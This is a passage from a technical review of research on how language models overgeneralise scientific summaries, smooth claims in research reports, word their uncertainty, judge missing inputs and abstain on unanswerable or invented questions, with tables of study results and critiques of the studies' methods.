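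Verb tense strongly influences the results. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. For all four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This reliance on tense makes the measure easy to apply consistently. A third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement was high (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95). But the measure gives equal weight to very different changes, as three of the published examples show.

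| Original | Summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer | It "is associated" with less cancer (DeepSeek) | Little besides the tense |
| Each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" (ChatGPT-4o) | An association became a cause |
| A vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" | It "is a safe and effective treatment option" (DeepSeek) | A procedure that surgeons could carry out became one that works |

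Readers also differ in how broadly they interpret such wording. In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that laypeople thought generic claims applied more widely than most scientists did, and that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the claims as broader still. A scientist might therefore write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with certain patients in mind, and a model could interpret the claim as covering many more patients.

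### Comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected the summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

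Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", and the paper uses similar words. But odds are not the same as a probability:

odds = share of texts that generalise ÷ share that do not

If 30% of the expert summaries generalised, for example, multiplying the odds by 4.85 would raise the share to about 68%, a little more than double. The difference is still large, but it varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo's odds were about twice the experts' and DeepSeek's were about 29 times the experts'. This part of the study included no Claude model, so it compared the experts only with models from families that did worse on the abstracts.

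### How a request for accuracy backfired

Peters and Chin-Yee tested three prompts on some of the models. The simple prompt asked for a summary, and the systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion.

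| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Five of the six models generalised more with the accuracy prompt than with the simple prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less. Across all the abstract summaries, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of generalising by 1.90, with an interval of 1.11 to 3.26. The p-value of 0.020 only just met the study's threshold of 0.025. The paper describes this result as "about twice as likely", but in its table the average share of summaries that generalised rises from 52.5% to 64.3%, an increase of a little over a fifth. DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that increase, and without it the average rises from 53.8% to 59.8%.

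For the two older models, the accuracy prompt mostly affected tense. Across all 200 abstracts, the number of summaries that changed past tense to present rose from 23 to 33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 41 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. New generics, a more worrying change, stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell from 51 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. New recommendations roughly doubled, but only from 3 to 7 and from 5 to 10, respectively. The paper doesn't break down the newer models' results this way, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek's much larger increase also came mainly from tense changes.

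Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, just as people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of it more often. Psychologists call this effect "ironic rebound". The researchers say that this explanation is untested and warn against treating models too much like people. A simple test would be a prompt that asks for the same thing without mentioning errors, such as "keep to the original text". If that prompt also made the summaries broader, rebound would be a poor explanation.

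Length is another possible cause. A summary counts as generalised if it contains even one generalised claim, so a prompt that led models to write more about the results would raise the number of generalised summaries even if each sentence was as careful as before. Measuring generalised claims as a share of all claims would show whether this happened.

Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, had a larger effect than either prompt. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

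### Research reports by models of 2026

No one seems to have retested the accuracy prompt on 2026 models. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) ran the closest recent experiment in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, which studied long reports that models wrote after searching the web. They call a conclusion "smoothed" when part of the evidence supports it but the conclusion as a whole is firmer or broader than the evidence allows.

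To measure this, a program extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. GPT-5 then scores how much each conclusion would have to change to match the evidence. A score of 1 means no change, and 2 means adding a caveat. A score of 3 means revising a material part of the claim, such as its scope or certainty. A score of 4 means recasting the conclusion, and 5 means replacing it.

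Scores of 3 or more were common in all seven systems. They made up 23% to 32% of conclusions for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science, but their advice was based on older models and an easier task. These results don't support extending it to research reports.

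Singha Roy and colleagues also tested instructions to calibrate claims to the evidence. Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrote their reports on 61 questions about AI research, with and without these instructions. For some rewrites, the models searched the web as before, and for others they received the full text of the documents they had cited. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
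|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

With the full documents, the instructions halved the share for both models. With web search, they helped Luna only slightly, probably because the models had read so little and couldn't include limitations from pages they hadn't read. In the original reports, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise worked from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters.

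The judge, GPT-5, did not receive the prompts, so it couldn't favour one condition by name. Its exact rates are less certain. Of the conclusions it scored 3 or more, a human annotator scored only 62% that high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as replacement judges, scored more harshly than GPT-5 but ranked the three systems in the test sample in the same order.

Like the EO score in the sensor-data audit, the scale has no penalty for claiming too little. In one published example, Sonnet 5 or Luna answered a question about how a model can learn new tasks without losing old skills. The original report recommended soft protection of important parameters over freezing them permanently, and scored 4. The version with documents and instructions listed both approaches as options, and scored 1. The second version may be right, since the judge found evidence that freezing also works, but readers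 who want to know which approach to choose no longer get an answer.

### A rule that rated almost everything too low

Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, measured claims rated too low. They assembled 16 packages of research papers, mostly about AI evaluation, and wrote 96 conclusions that a reader might draw from a whole package. People rated the support for 61 of these as moderate and for 35 as weak. Moderate meant that benchmark results or several consistent sources directly supported the conclusion, and weak meant that the support was partial, indirect or disputed. Two people separately rated 12 of the conclusions and agreed on all of them.

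The researchers then had a language model extract the evidence and a program rate each conclusion. This was not a prompt instruction, because the program applied fixed rules in this order:

1. If no paper supports the conclusion, rate it "insufficient evidence".
2. If the package lacks relevant outside validation, doesn't cover the whole capability, or contains an unresolved mismatch between a benchmark and what it claims to measure, rate it "uncertain".
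3. If at least two complementary kinds of paper support it and no serious gap remains, rate it "moderate".
4. Otherwise, rate it "weak".

The program agreed with people on only 3 of the 96 conclusions. The two single cases in the bottom row of this table follow from the published scores.

| People's rating | Moderate | Weak | Uncertain | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (61) | 2 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
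| Weak (35) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33 |

Some of this disagreement was inevitable because people had only two labels and the program had four. But even if "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" count as "weak", the program rated 94 of the 96 conclusions weak and got 37 right. Rating everything moderate would have got 61 right. Kimi-K2.6, a language model asked directly for the ratings, got 66 right.

Fu and colleagues trace the failure to a confusion between narrow claims and unsupported ones. If a paper shows that one method beats another on a particular dataset, the claim that it did better on that dataset is fully supported, even if nobody has tested the method anywhere else. The lack of other tests is a reason not to claim that the method is better in general, but it doesn't weaken the narrower claim. The researchers gave their human raters an explicit rule making this distinction, but step 2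 of the program lowers the rating when outside validation is missing. Step 3 also prevents a claim from getting a moderate rating if only one kind of paper directly supports it.

This confusion can't explain every low rating. According to the published rules, the program uses "insufficient evidence" only when it finds no supporting paper, yet it gave that rating to 54 conclusions that people had judged to have at least some support. Either the program failed to link many conclusions to their papers, or the code differs from the published rules. The researchers also tested a version that was not supposed to lower ratings for limited scope, and it got only 1 of the 96 right. That result is consistent with most of the errors having another cause.

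### The effect of offering more labels

To find out what caused the low ratings, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to rate the same 96 conclusions directly. They scored the ratings from 0 to 1 with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "moderate" and "weak". F1 is calculated as in Setiawan's conflict check, but from matching labels instead of matching words.

| Method | Average macro-F1 | Share of the total fall |
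|---|---|---|
| Model chooses from two labels | 0.530 | |
| Model chooses from four labels | 0.223 | 63% |
| Four labels, plus information about gaps and scope | 0.219 | 1% |
| Full program | 0.041 | 36% |

Most of the drop came from adding "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to the choices, while information about actual gaps in the evidence made almost no difference. A bounded prompt that offers these labels may make a model use them more often, whether or not the evidence has gaps.

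The 63% figure needs some caution because the human ratings never include the two extra labels, so every use of them counts as an error, even when the doubt is sensible. When the researchers converted both labels to "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose from 0.270 to 0.647, above the 0.555 it scored with two labels. Its use of the extra labels evidently depended partly on the strength of the evidence. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash recovered most of their losses but stayed slightly below their two-label scores.

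### General requests and rules about scope

A request not to introduce inaccuracies doesn't specify what counts as inaccurate. If a model treats "is effective" as a fair restatement of "was better than a placebo over 26 weeks", the request gives it no reason to change the wording. A rule about scope could be more specific: "Name the people studied, the length of the study and the comparison, and claim nothing beyond them." To prevent claims that are too weak, the rule could add, "Do not weaken a finding just because the study was limited."

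A specific rule would probably do better than a general request, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two on the same texts. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend one such rule, that developers make models report results in the past tense, but they did not test it. Their scoring would also overstate the rule's benefit, because almost any summary in the past tense would pass. For example, "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment option" still omits the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim about safety.

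The halving that Singha Roy and colleagues found is the best evidence that more targeted instructions can help, at least when the model has the full documents. But they didn't test a general request for accuracy for comparison, so simpler wording might have produced the same improvement. The failed scope rule in Fu and colleagues' program is weak evidence against scope rules in prompts, because it was code and may have run without links to the supporting papers.

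A direct test could compare the simple prompt, the accuracy prompt and a scope rule on the 100 medical abstracts. Readers who didn't know which prompt was used would check whether each summary kept the group studied, the duration, the comparison, and the difference between an association and a cause. They would also count findings that the summary stated more weakly than the abstract did. A second test could use the 61 conclusions that people rated as moderately supported, because a rule that works should leave most of them unchanged.

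## Asking a model to state its uncertainty

Rules about scope limit what a model claims. A bounded prompt also tells the model how firmly to word its claims. Take a sentence about the invented sleep record: "Stress about work probably kept this person awake." It can be right or wrong in three separate ways:

- Support: whether the record justifies the claim. Here it doesn't.
- Confidence: how sure the model is. Researchers often estimate this by asking the same question many times and counting how often the claim comes back.
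- Decisiveness: how sure the sentence sounds. "Probably" sounds fairly sure.

A bounded prompt asks a model to be as decisive as the evidence warrants. Most research on stated uncertainty measures whether a model's decisiveness matches its confidence, which is easier to test but can give a different result.

### Scoring the match between wording and confidence

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call this match faithful calibration. To measure it, they have a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, split an answer into separate claims and rate the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. The tested model then answers the same question 20 more times. For each claim, a new answer counts as 1 if it agrees, 0 if it disagrees and 0.5 if the judge can't tell. The average of these scores is the tested model's confidence in that claim.

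faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the answer

Two of the published examples come from GPT-4o-mini. When asked who produced the film *Yuva*, it answered "A.R. Rahman" without a hedge, so its decisiveness was 1.0. Its confidence was 0.40 because many of its other answers to the question gave different names. The faithfulness score is therefore 1 − |1.0 − 0.40| = 0.40. When asked who wrote the film *Partner*, it answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar", with a decisiveness of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.10, for a score of 0.85. Both names are wrong, but the second answer scores higher because its decisiveness is closer to the model's confidence.

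The next table applies the formula to four sentences about the sleep record. The ratings are invented.

| Sentence | Supported? | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The night was short because sleep began late." | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Perhaps the night was short because sleep began late." | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Stress about work kept this person awake." | No | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
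| "Stress about work probably kept this person awake." | No | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The formula doesn't use the record, so the hedged guess about stress gets a perfect score, and a supported inference with a needless "perhaps" gets the lowest.

The measure also handles admissions of ignorance badly. Liu and colleagues exclude answers that decline the question, but the measure still scores some admissions as claims. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replied that the authorship of *The New Troy* was uncertain. The judge rated this statement as hesitant (0.35) but the model as fully confident in it (1.0), because nearly all its other answers were similar. The answer therefore scored only 0.35. A model that consistently reports the same gap in a record could lose points in the same way.

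### What a simple instruction adds

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, mostly about general knowledge, science and maths. They compared a plain prompt with four short instructions. The basic one told the model to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging this answer". The other three asked the model to hedge in line with its genuine confidence, to express uncertainty as a human would, or to base its report only on its own perception.

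The score for each set of questions gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model can't do well just by getting many easy questions. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. With the plain prompt, the models averaged from 0.36 to 0.54 and often answered without hedging even when their confidence was very low. The table shows the averages for five of the models.

| Model | Plain | Basic | Genuine | Human | Perception |
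|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Tulu3-70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The best wording for each model added between 0.01 and 0.20. Asking for human-like uncertainty worked best for Gemini but was the least helpful of the four wordings for GPT-4o-mini. No wording was best for every model, so a developer would have to test the wording on the model in use.

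These gains may reflect general caution more than self-knowledge. If a model worded every claim as equally likely to be true or false, its decisiveness would always be 0.5, which would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. It would score about 0.75, higher than any average in the table, even though it worded confident claims and guesses the same way. Liu and colleagues also compared the models' average decisiveness with their average confidence across the question sets. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23, so these models hardly sounded more decisive on question sets where their confidence was higher.

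Explicitly asking for caution didn't reliably help either. When the basic instruction was followed by a statement that the model had a shy and bashful personality, the scores of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini fell by 0.03 to 0.04, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 0.04. The researchers' more elaborate prompts, such as worked examples with reasoning, raised scores by at most 0.08.

### Telling a model that it knows its own mind

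Liu and colleagues then developed longer prompts based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the prompts, using three strategies. One tells the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another tells the model that it is very good at sensing how sure it is. The third adds to this description a list of phrases with matching probabilities, such as "highly likely" for 0.87, "probably" for 0.69 and "unlikely" for 0.21.

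The combined strategy worked best. It raised the 14 models' average scores from a range of 0.39–0.60 with the basic instruction to 0.63–0.69. Tulu3-70B gained the most, from 0.39 to 0.63. Accuracy changed by between −4 and +8 percentage points, so the models generally became more faithful without becoming less accurate.

One set of questions, which asked whether a proposed answer contained a hallucination, inflates the gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. With the plain prompt and all four simple instructions, Gemini scored 0.00 on this set and GPT-4o-mini scored no more than 0.10. A score of zero means that wording and confidence were at opposite extremes every time, which looks more like a scoring problem with very short replies than a real behaviour. Without this set, Gemini's gain over the basic instruction falls from 0.12 to 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.13 to 0.09.

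The researchers removed the metacognitive description but kept the list of phrases, to test whether the description mattered. The table shows the results for questions about little-known people and works.

| Model | Basic instruction | Phrase list only | Description and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
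| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The list alone produced between half and four-fifths of the improvement. Part of this gain may only reflect the similarity between the list and the judge, which use nearly the same scale. In the judge's examples, a sentence with "little chance" has a decisiveness of 0.129, and the list gives that phrase a probability of 0.1285. Still, giving a model a fixed vocabulary is useful if readers get the same one. The description helped even without the list, though it's hard to say why, since telling a model that it has good self-knowledge doesn't improve its self-knowledge.

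Human raters also favoured the metacognitive prompts, choosing them over the basic instruction in 83% of comparisons. Three graduate students in language technology compared answers from three models, with 40 questions per model. For each question, they saw three answers produced with each prompt and chose the set that conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully and reliably, and their choices agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89). They were told not to let correctness affect their choice, so the ratings show that the hedges were more informative about the model, but not that its claims had better support.

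### Turning a known probability into words

In these tests, a model could hedge poorly because it misjudged its own confidence or because it chose the wrong word for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only the choice of words by giving models the numbers. Each prompt contained 100 estimates, presented as another program's output, of a risk such as the chance of a catastrophic flood next year. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

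The likelihood of an event and the certainty of a prediction about it are different properties. If all the estimates are close to 5%, the event is unlikely and the prediction is quite certain. If they range from 20% to 80%, the prediction is much less certain. The researchers created 100 sets of estimates covering ten levels of likelihood and ten of certainty, and presented them in six contexts, including cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations.

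The calibration score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether a model uses phrases that express higher likelihood for higher risks. For example, a model loses points if it calls a 35% risk "likely" and a 65% risk "unlikely". It also loses points for leaving some of the seven phrases unused.

| Model | Likelihood | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
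| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 always chose the same likelihood phrase for the same numbers, and its phrases differed from expert reference values by an average of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other models were off by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine models overstated likelihood on average.

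To express uncertainty, every model mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". No model's calibration improved when the prompt supplied the two values that summarised each set of 100 numbers, and some smaller models did slightly worse, so the difficulty wasn't in reading the numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble putting the numbers into words.

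The uncertainty scores make this failure look worse than it was, because the scoring heavily penalizes unused phrases. A model that used only three of the seven phrases, in perfect order, could score at most 0.56. One that chose among all seven at random would score about 0.5, more than any of the nine models scored. The models also had little reason to use all seven. The published settings imply that the standard deviation of the estimates never exceeded about 7 percentage points, and few people would call a forecast of 45%, give or take 7 points, "completely uncertain".

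The main score also measured certainty by a setting that works like the amount of data behind a prediction, which isn't quite the same as how widely the estimates vary. Rescoring the answers by their actual spread raised GPT-5.4 from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B from 0.33 to 0.54. Both models still did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood, but by less.

If a product already has a reliable probability, a few lines of code could consistently turn it into a phrase, such as "highly likely" for 0.87, without a language model. The models in the sensor-data audit had no such number, so they had to judge the strength of the evidence as well as put it into words.

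### Predicting the effect of a missing input

Bounded prompts also tell models to acknowledge missing data. A model can report that a field is blank by copying from the record, but deciding whether the blank matters takes judgement. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested that judgement in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* by asking models whether a missing input would change their answers and then supplying the input.

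The study tested ten vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Two were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the other eight were openly available models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In one task, a model listed a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster. It then gave the list it would give if it also had the other input, and labelled the input it had "sufficient" or "insufficient". In a separate run, the model received both inputs.

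The other tasks worked the same way. In one, models answered questions about driving scenes after being given only three of the car's six camera views. The remaining two were maths problems, one about the symmetry of a function and the other about the maximum flow through a network, each presented as text or as a picture. The table gives the median for each task.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Labelled "insufficient" | Labels followed by a change | Changes with the label |
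|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100% | 58.6% |
| Function symmetry | 0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Network flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, they never changed.

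The last two columns show how well the "insufficient" label predicted a change. On the driving questions, the label was usually right and caught more than half of the changes, although this test had only 55 questions. On film genres, it missed about 86% of the changes, and the answers it did flag changed 77.6% of the time, compared with about 70% of all answers. For the eight open models, the label beat random labelling by a median of only 6.4 percentage points.

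In the maths problems, however, the text and the picture contain the same information, so a model that rates either one as sufficient is right about the evidence. Its answer may still change when it is given the other, because it reads graphs less accurately than formulas. In these cases, the model has misjudged its own ability rather than the importance of missing information.

### How much of the gap is real?

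The genre results depend on a strict comparison that counts adding or dropping one genre as a changed answer. With a looser rule that ignored small differences, the eight open models changed 62.9% of their answers instead of 72.1%, still far more than they predicted.

A more serious problem is that the genre lists are unstable even when the evidence stays the same. Switching between the short prompt and the longer self-assessment prompt changed the open models' lists for 59.8% of the single inputs. Supplying the missing input while using the short prompt both times changed the lists at a similar rate, 60.6%. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the restored information from a general sensitivity to different input. Much of the change on this task may therefore have little to do with the poster or the plot. The driving results are more convincing, since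 switching prompts changed only 19.0% of single-input answers. Running the same prompt several times with random variation would show how often each answer changes on its own.

The prompt also encouraged models to predict no change by stating that repeating their answer was "the expected answer" whenever the missing input would add nothing. For two of the larger open models, removing that sentence from the prompt raised the predicted rate of change on film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%, while the actual rate was 68.8%. A model's statement about missing evidence therefore depends heavily on the prompt's wording, but none of the four alternative wordings that Javadov and colleagues tried removed the overall tendency to underestimate change.

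Letting two small Gemma models reason before answering had mixed effects. When they had only a film's poster, one labelled it insufficient 56.7% of the time, up from 5.9% without reasoning, and the other 39.3%, up from 15.2%. This was sensible, since adding the plot summary changed most of their answers. When they had only the plot summary, their use of the label increased much less. Across all four tasks, the gap between predicted and actual change stayed almost the same.

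Models located the evidence more accurately once they had received all of it. After receiving all six camera views, they sometimes answered that one group of three would have been enough. The benchmark's annotations mark which view supports each answer, and in 283 of 291 such cases the model's chosen group included that view. So models seem to have trouble mainly with judging evidence they haven't received.

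A warning that missing activity data could change the explanation is therefore worth taking seriously, but a statement that the available data are sufficient is only weak evidence that they are. A developer can check directly by filling in the missing value with a few plausible numbers and running the prompt again. If the explanation of a short night changes when the activity reading goes from low to high, the missing reading matters, even if the model's output described the available data as sufficient.

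### Hedges on claims without evidence

An uncertainty instruction can make a model sound less sure, and a good one can make its wording better reflect how consistently it would give the same answer. But a model can give the same answer consistently without having evidence for it. Suppose a model attributes the short night to work stress in all 20 of its other answers because stress is a common explanation for poor sleep. Its confidence, measured by consistency, is then 1.0, and an instruction to express that confidence faithfully would favour removing "probably". The claim would sound firmer even though the record doesn't mention stress.

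The reverse can happen with a supported inference. If a small model reaches the conclusion that a late start accounts for the whole shortfall in sleep only half the time, a faithful hedge would assign a 50% probability to something that follows from simple arithmetic. In both cases, a hedge that accurately reports the model's uncertainty misleads the reader about what the record supports.

When a model explains supplied data, it therefore has to check whether the record supports a claim before choosing a hedge. It should remove any claim that nothing in the record supports, like the hedged causes in the sensor-data audit. Hedges are useful for the remaining inferences, where the record supports a conclusion but doesn't prove it. A prompt could ask for these two steps in order and require a reason for each hedge, such as "the activity reading is missing". The reader could then check the reason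 against the record, which isn't possible with a bare "probably".

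## Model size and model family

A developer whose model keeps adding unsupported claims could switch to a larger model instead of rewriting the prompt. The sensor-data audit can't show whether that would help, because its three models differed in more than size. Two recent studies compare models of different sizes within the same family and show how well they recognise missing information. Neither study varied the instructions, so they don't show how much a bounded prompt would change the models' behaviour.

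### Two sizes from each of five families

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Half the questions had no answer. In two collections, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the models received text to answer from, and the unanswerable questions were ones the text didn't answer. The table shows average results for these two collections, with the smaller model first in each cell.

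| Family and sizes | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 29.0%, 6.5% | 27.4%, 43.6% | 0.79, 0.89 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 35.0%, 25.7% | 31.1%, 19.8% | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 29.1%, 13.9% | 43.2%, 53.9% | 0.72, 0.83 |
| Ministral 3, 3B and 14B | 17.3%, 36.2% | 33.1%, 9.1% | 0.84, 0.88 |
| Phi-4, 4B and 14B | 38.3%, 13.8% | 18.5%, 40.1% | 0.79, 0.87 |

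The researchers inferred each decision from the model's scores for the first word of its reply. The inferred decision matched the one in the full reply 97.6% of the time.

In four of the five families, the larger model answered fewer unanswerable questions. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models also declined many more answerable questions, while the larger Gemma model declined fewer. In the fifth family, Ministral, the larger model was less cautious than the smaller one.

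When a model improves on one error rate and gets worse on the other, the two rates alone don't show whether it is better at telling the cases apart. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the bolder one. But the bolder model might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The paper therefore compares methods at the same answer rate.

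AUROC, the last column of the table, also accounts for differences in caution. It is the probability that a model leans more towards answering a randomly chosen answerable question than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC rose with size in all five families, so the larger models separated the two kinds of question better, but how readily they answered varied from family to family.

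If a bounded prompt mainly makes a model more cautious, a larger model should lose fewer good answers for the same reduction in unsupported ones. This prediction still needs a test with both bounded and open prompts, and it may depend on the model having text to check. In the third collection, which supplies no text and asks about topics such as unsolved problems and future events, AUROC fell slightly with size for Qwen and Phi.

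### Larger models and invented concepts

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested a longer series of model sizes using concepts that don't exist. A program built more than 60,000 names from pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of text. The researchers then asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Any answer other than an abstention counted as a failure. The models received no evidence, so they had to detect unfamiliar names from memory, which is harder than detecting that a supplied record lacks a fact.

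The table gives the average failure rate over the four questions. Terms are technical vocabulary, and named entities include events, places and creative works.

| Model | Terms | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.3% | 21.0% |

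Qwen 3 improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32B model did about as badly on named entities as the smallest model. Llama 70B failed twice as often as Llama 8B on terms and four times as often on named entities.

Llama's results depended heavily on the question. When asked directly whether an invented term existed, the 70B model failed 10.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the 8B model. When asked what the term meant, the 70B model failed 50.9% of the time and the 8B model 26.4%. The larger model was no worse at recognising an invented term, but it more often accepted a question's assumption that the term was real. The bounded prompt in the sensor-data audit carries a similar risk because it assumes that each unusual day has something to explain.

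The smaller models may also have done well partly because they tended to decline questions in general. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B declined relatively often even when asked about common, real concepts. Jung and Gonen's comparison with real concepts leaves out the 32B and 70B models, so it can't show whether the larger models' extra failures came with more useful answers.

Parameter count was a poor guide to how a model would treat something it had no information about, and differences between families were larger than differences between sizes. Among six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the failure rate on terms ranged from 5% for Qwen 3 8B to 69% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 2 9B, an older model from the same developer, failed 13% of the time. Specialised training also had large effects on models of the same size. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, failed on 47% of questions about invented medical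 terms, compared with 90% for the ordinary Gemma 3 4B. But SaulLM 7B, a legal model, failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model Mistral 7B.

Even a correct abstention can include an unsupported claim. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about related subjects.

### Models trained to reason

Training a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help it abstain. Jung and Gonen cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers many kinds of unanswerable question, as evidence that such training makes abstention worse. Nguyen and colleagues cite it and two other benchmarks to make the broader point that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

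The tests with invented concepts support the same conclusion, although the comparison is less exact. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, had an average failure rate of 45% on terms, far higher than that of any Qwen 3 model.

However, more reasoning by the same model seemed to help. GPT-OSS-20B failed on 47% of questions about terms at its low reasoning setting and 29% at medium. These rates cover only replies that reached a final answer, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before giving one. The questions it finished may have been easier, which would exaggerate the improvement.

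These experiments also don't test whether reasoning helps a model follow a bounded prompt, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5-nano's reasoning step explains its large improvement in the sensor-data audit.

### Several rules for a very small model

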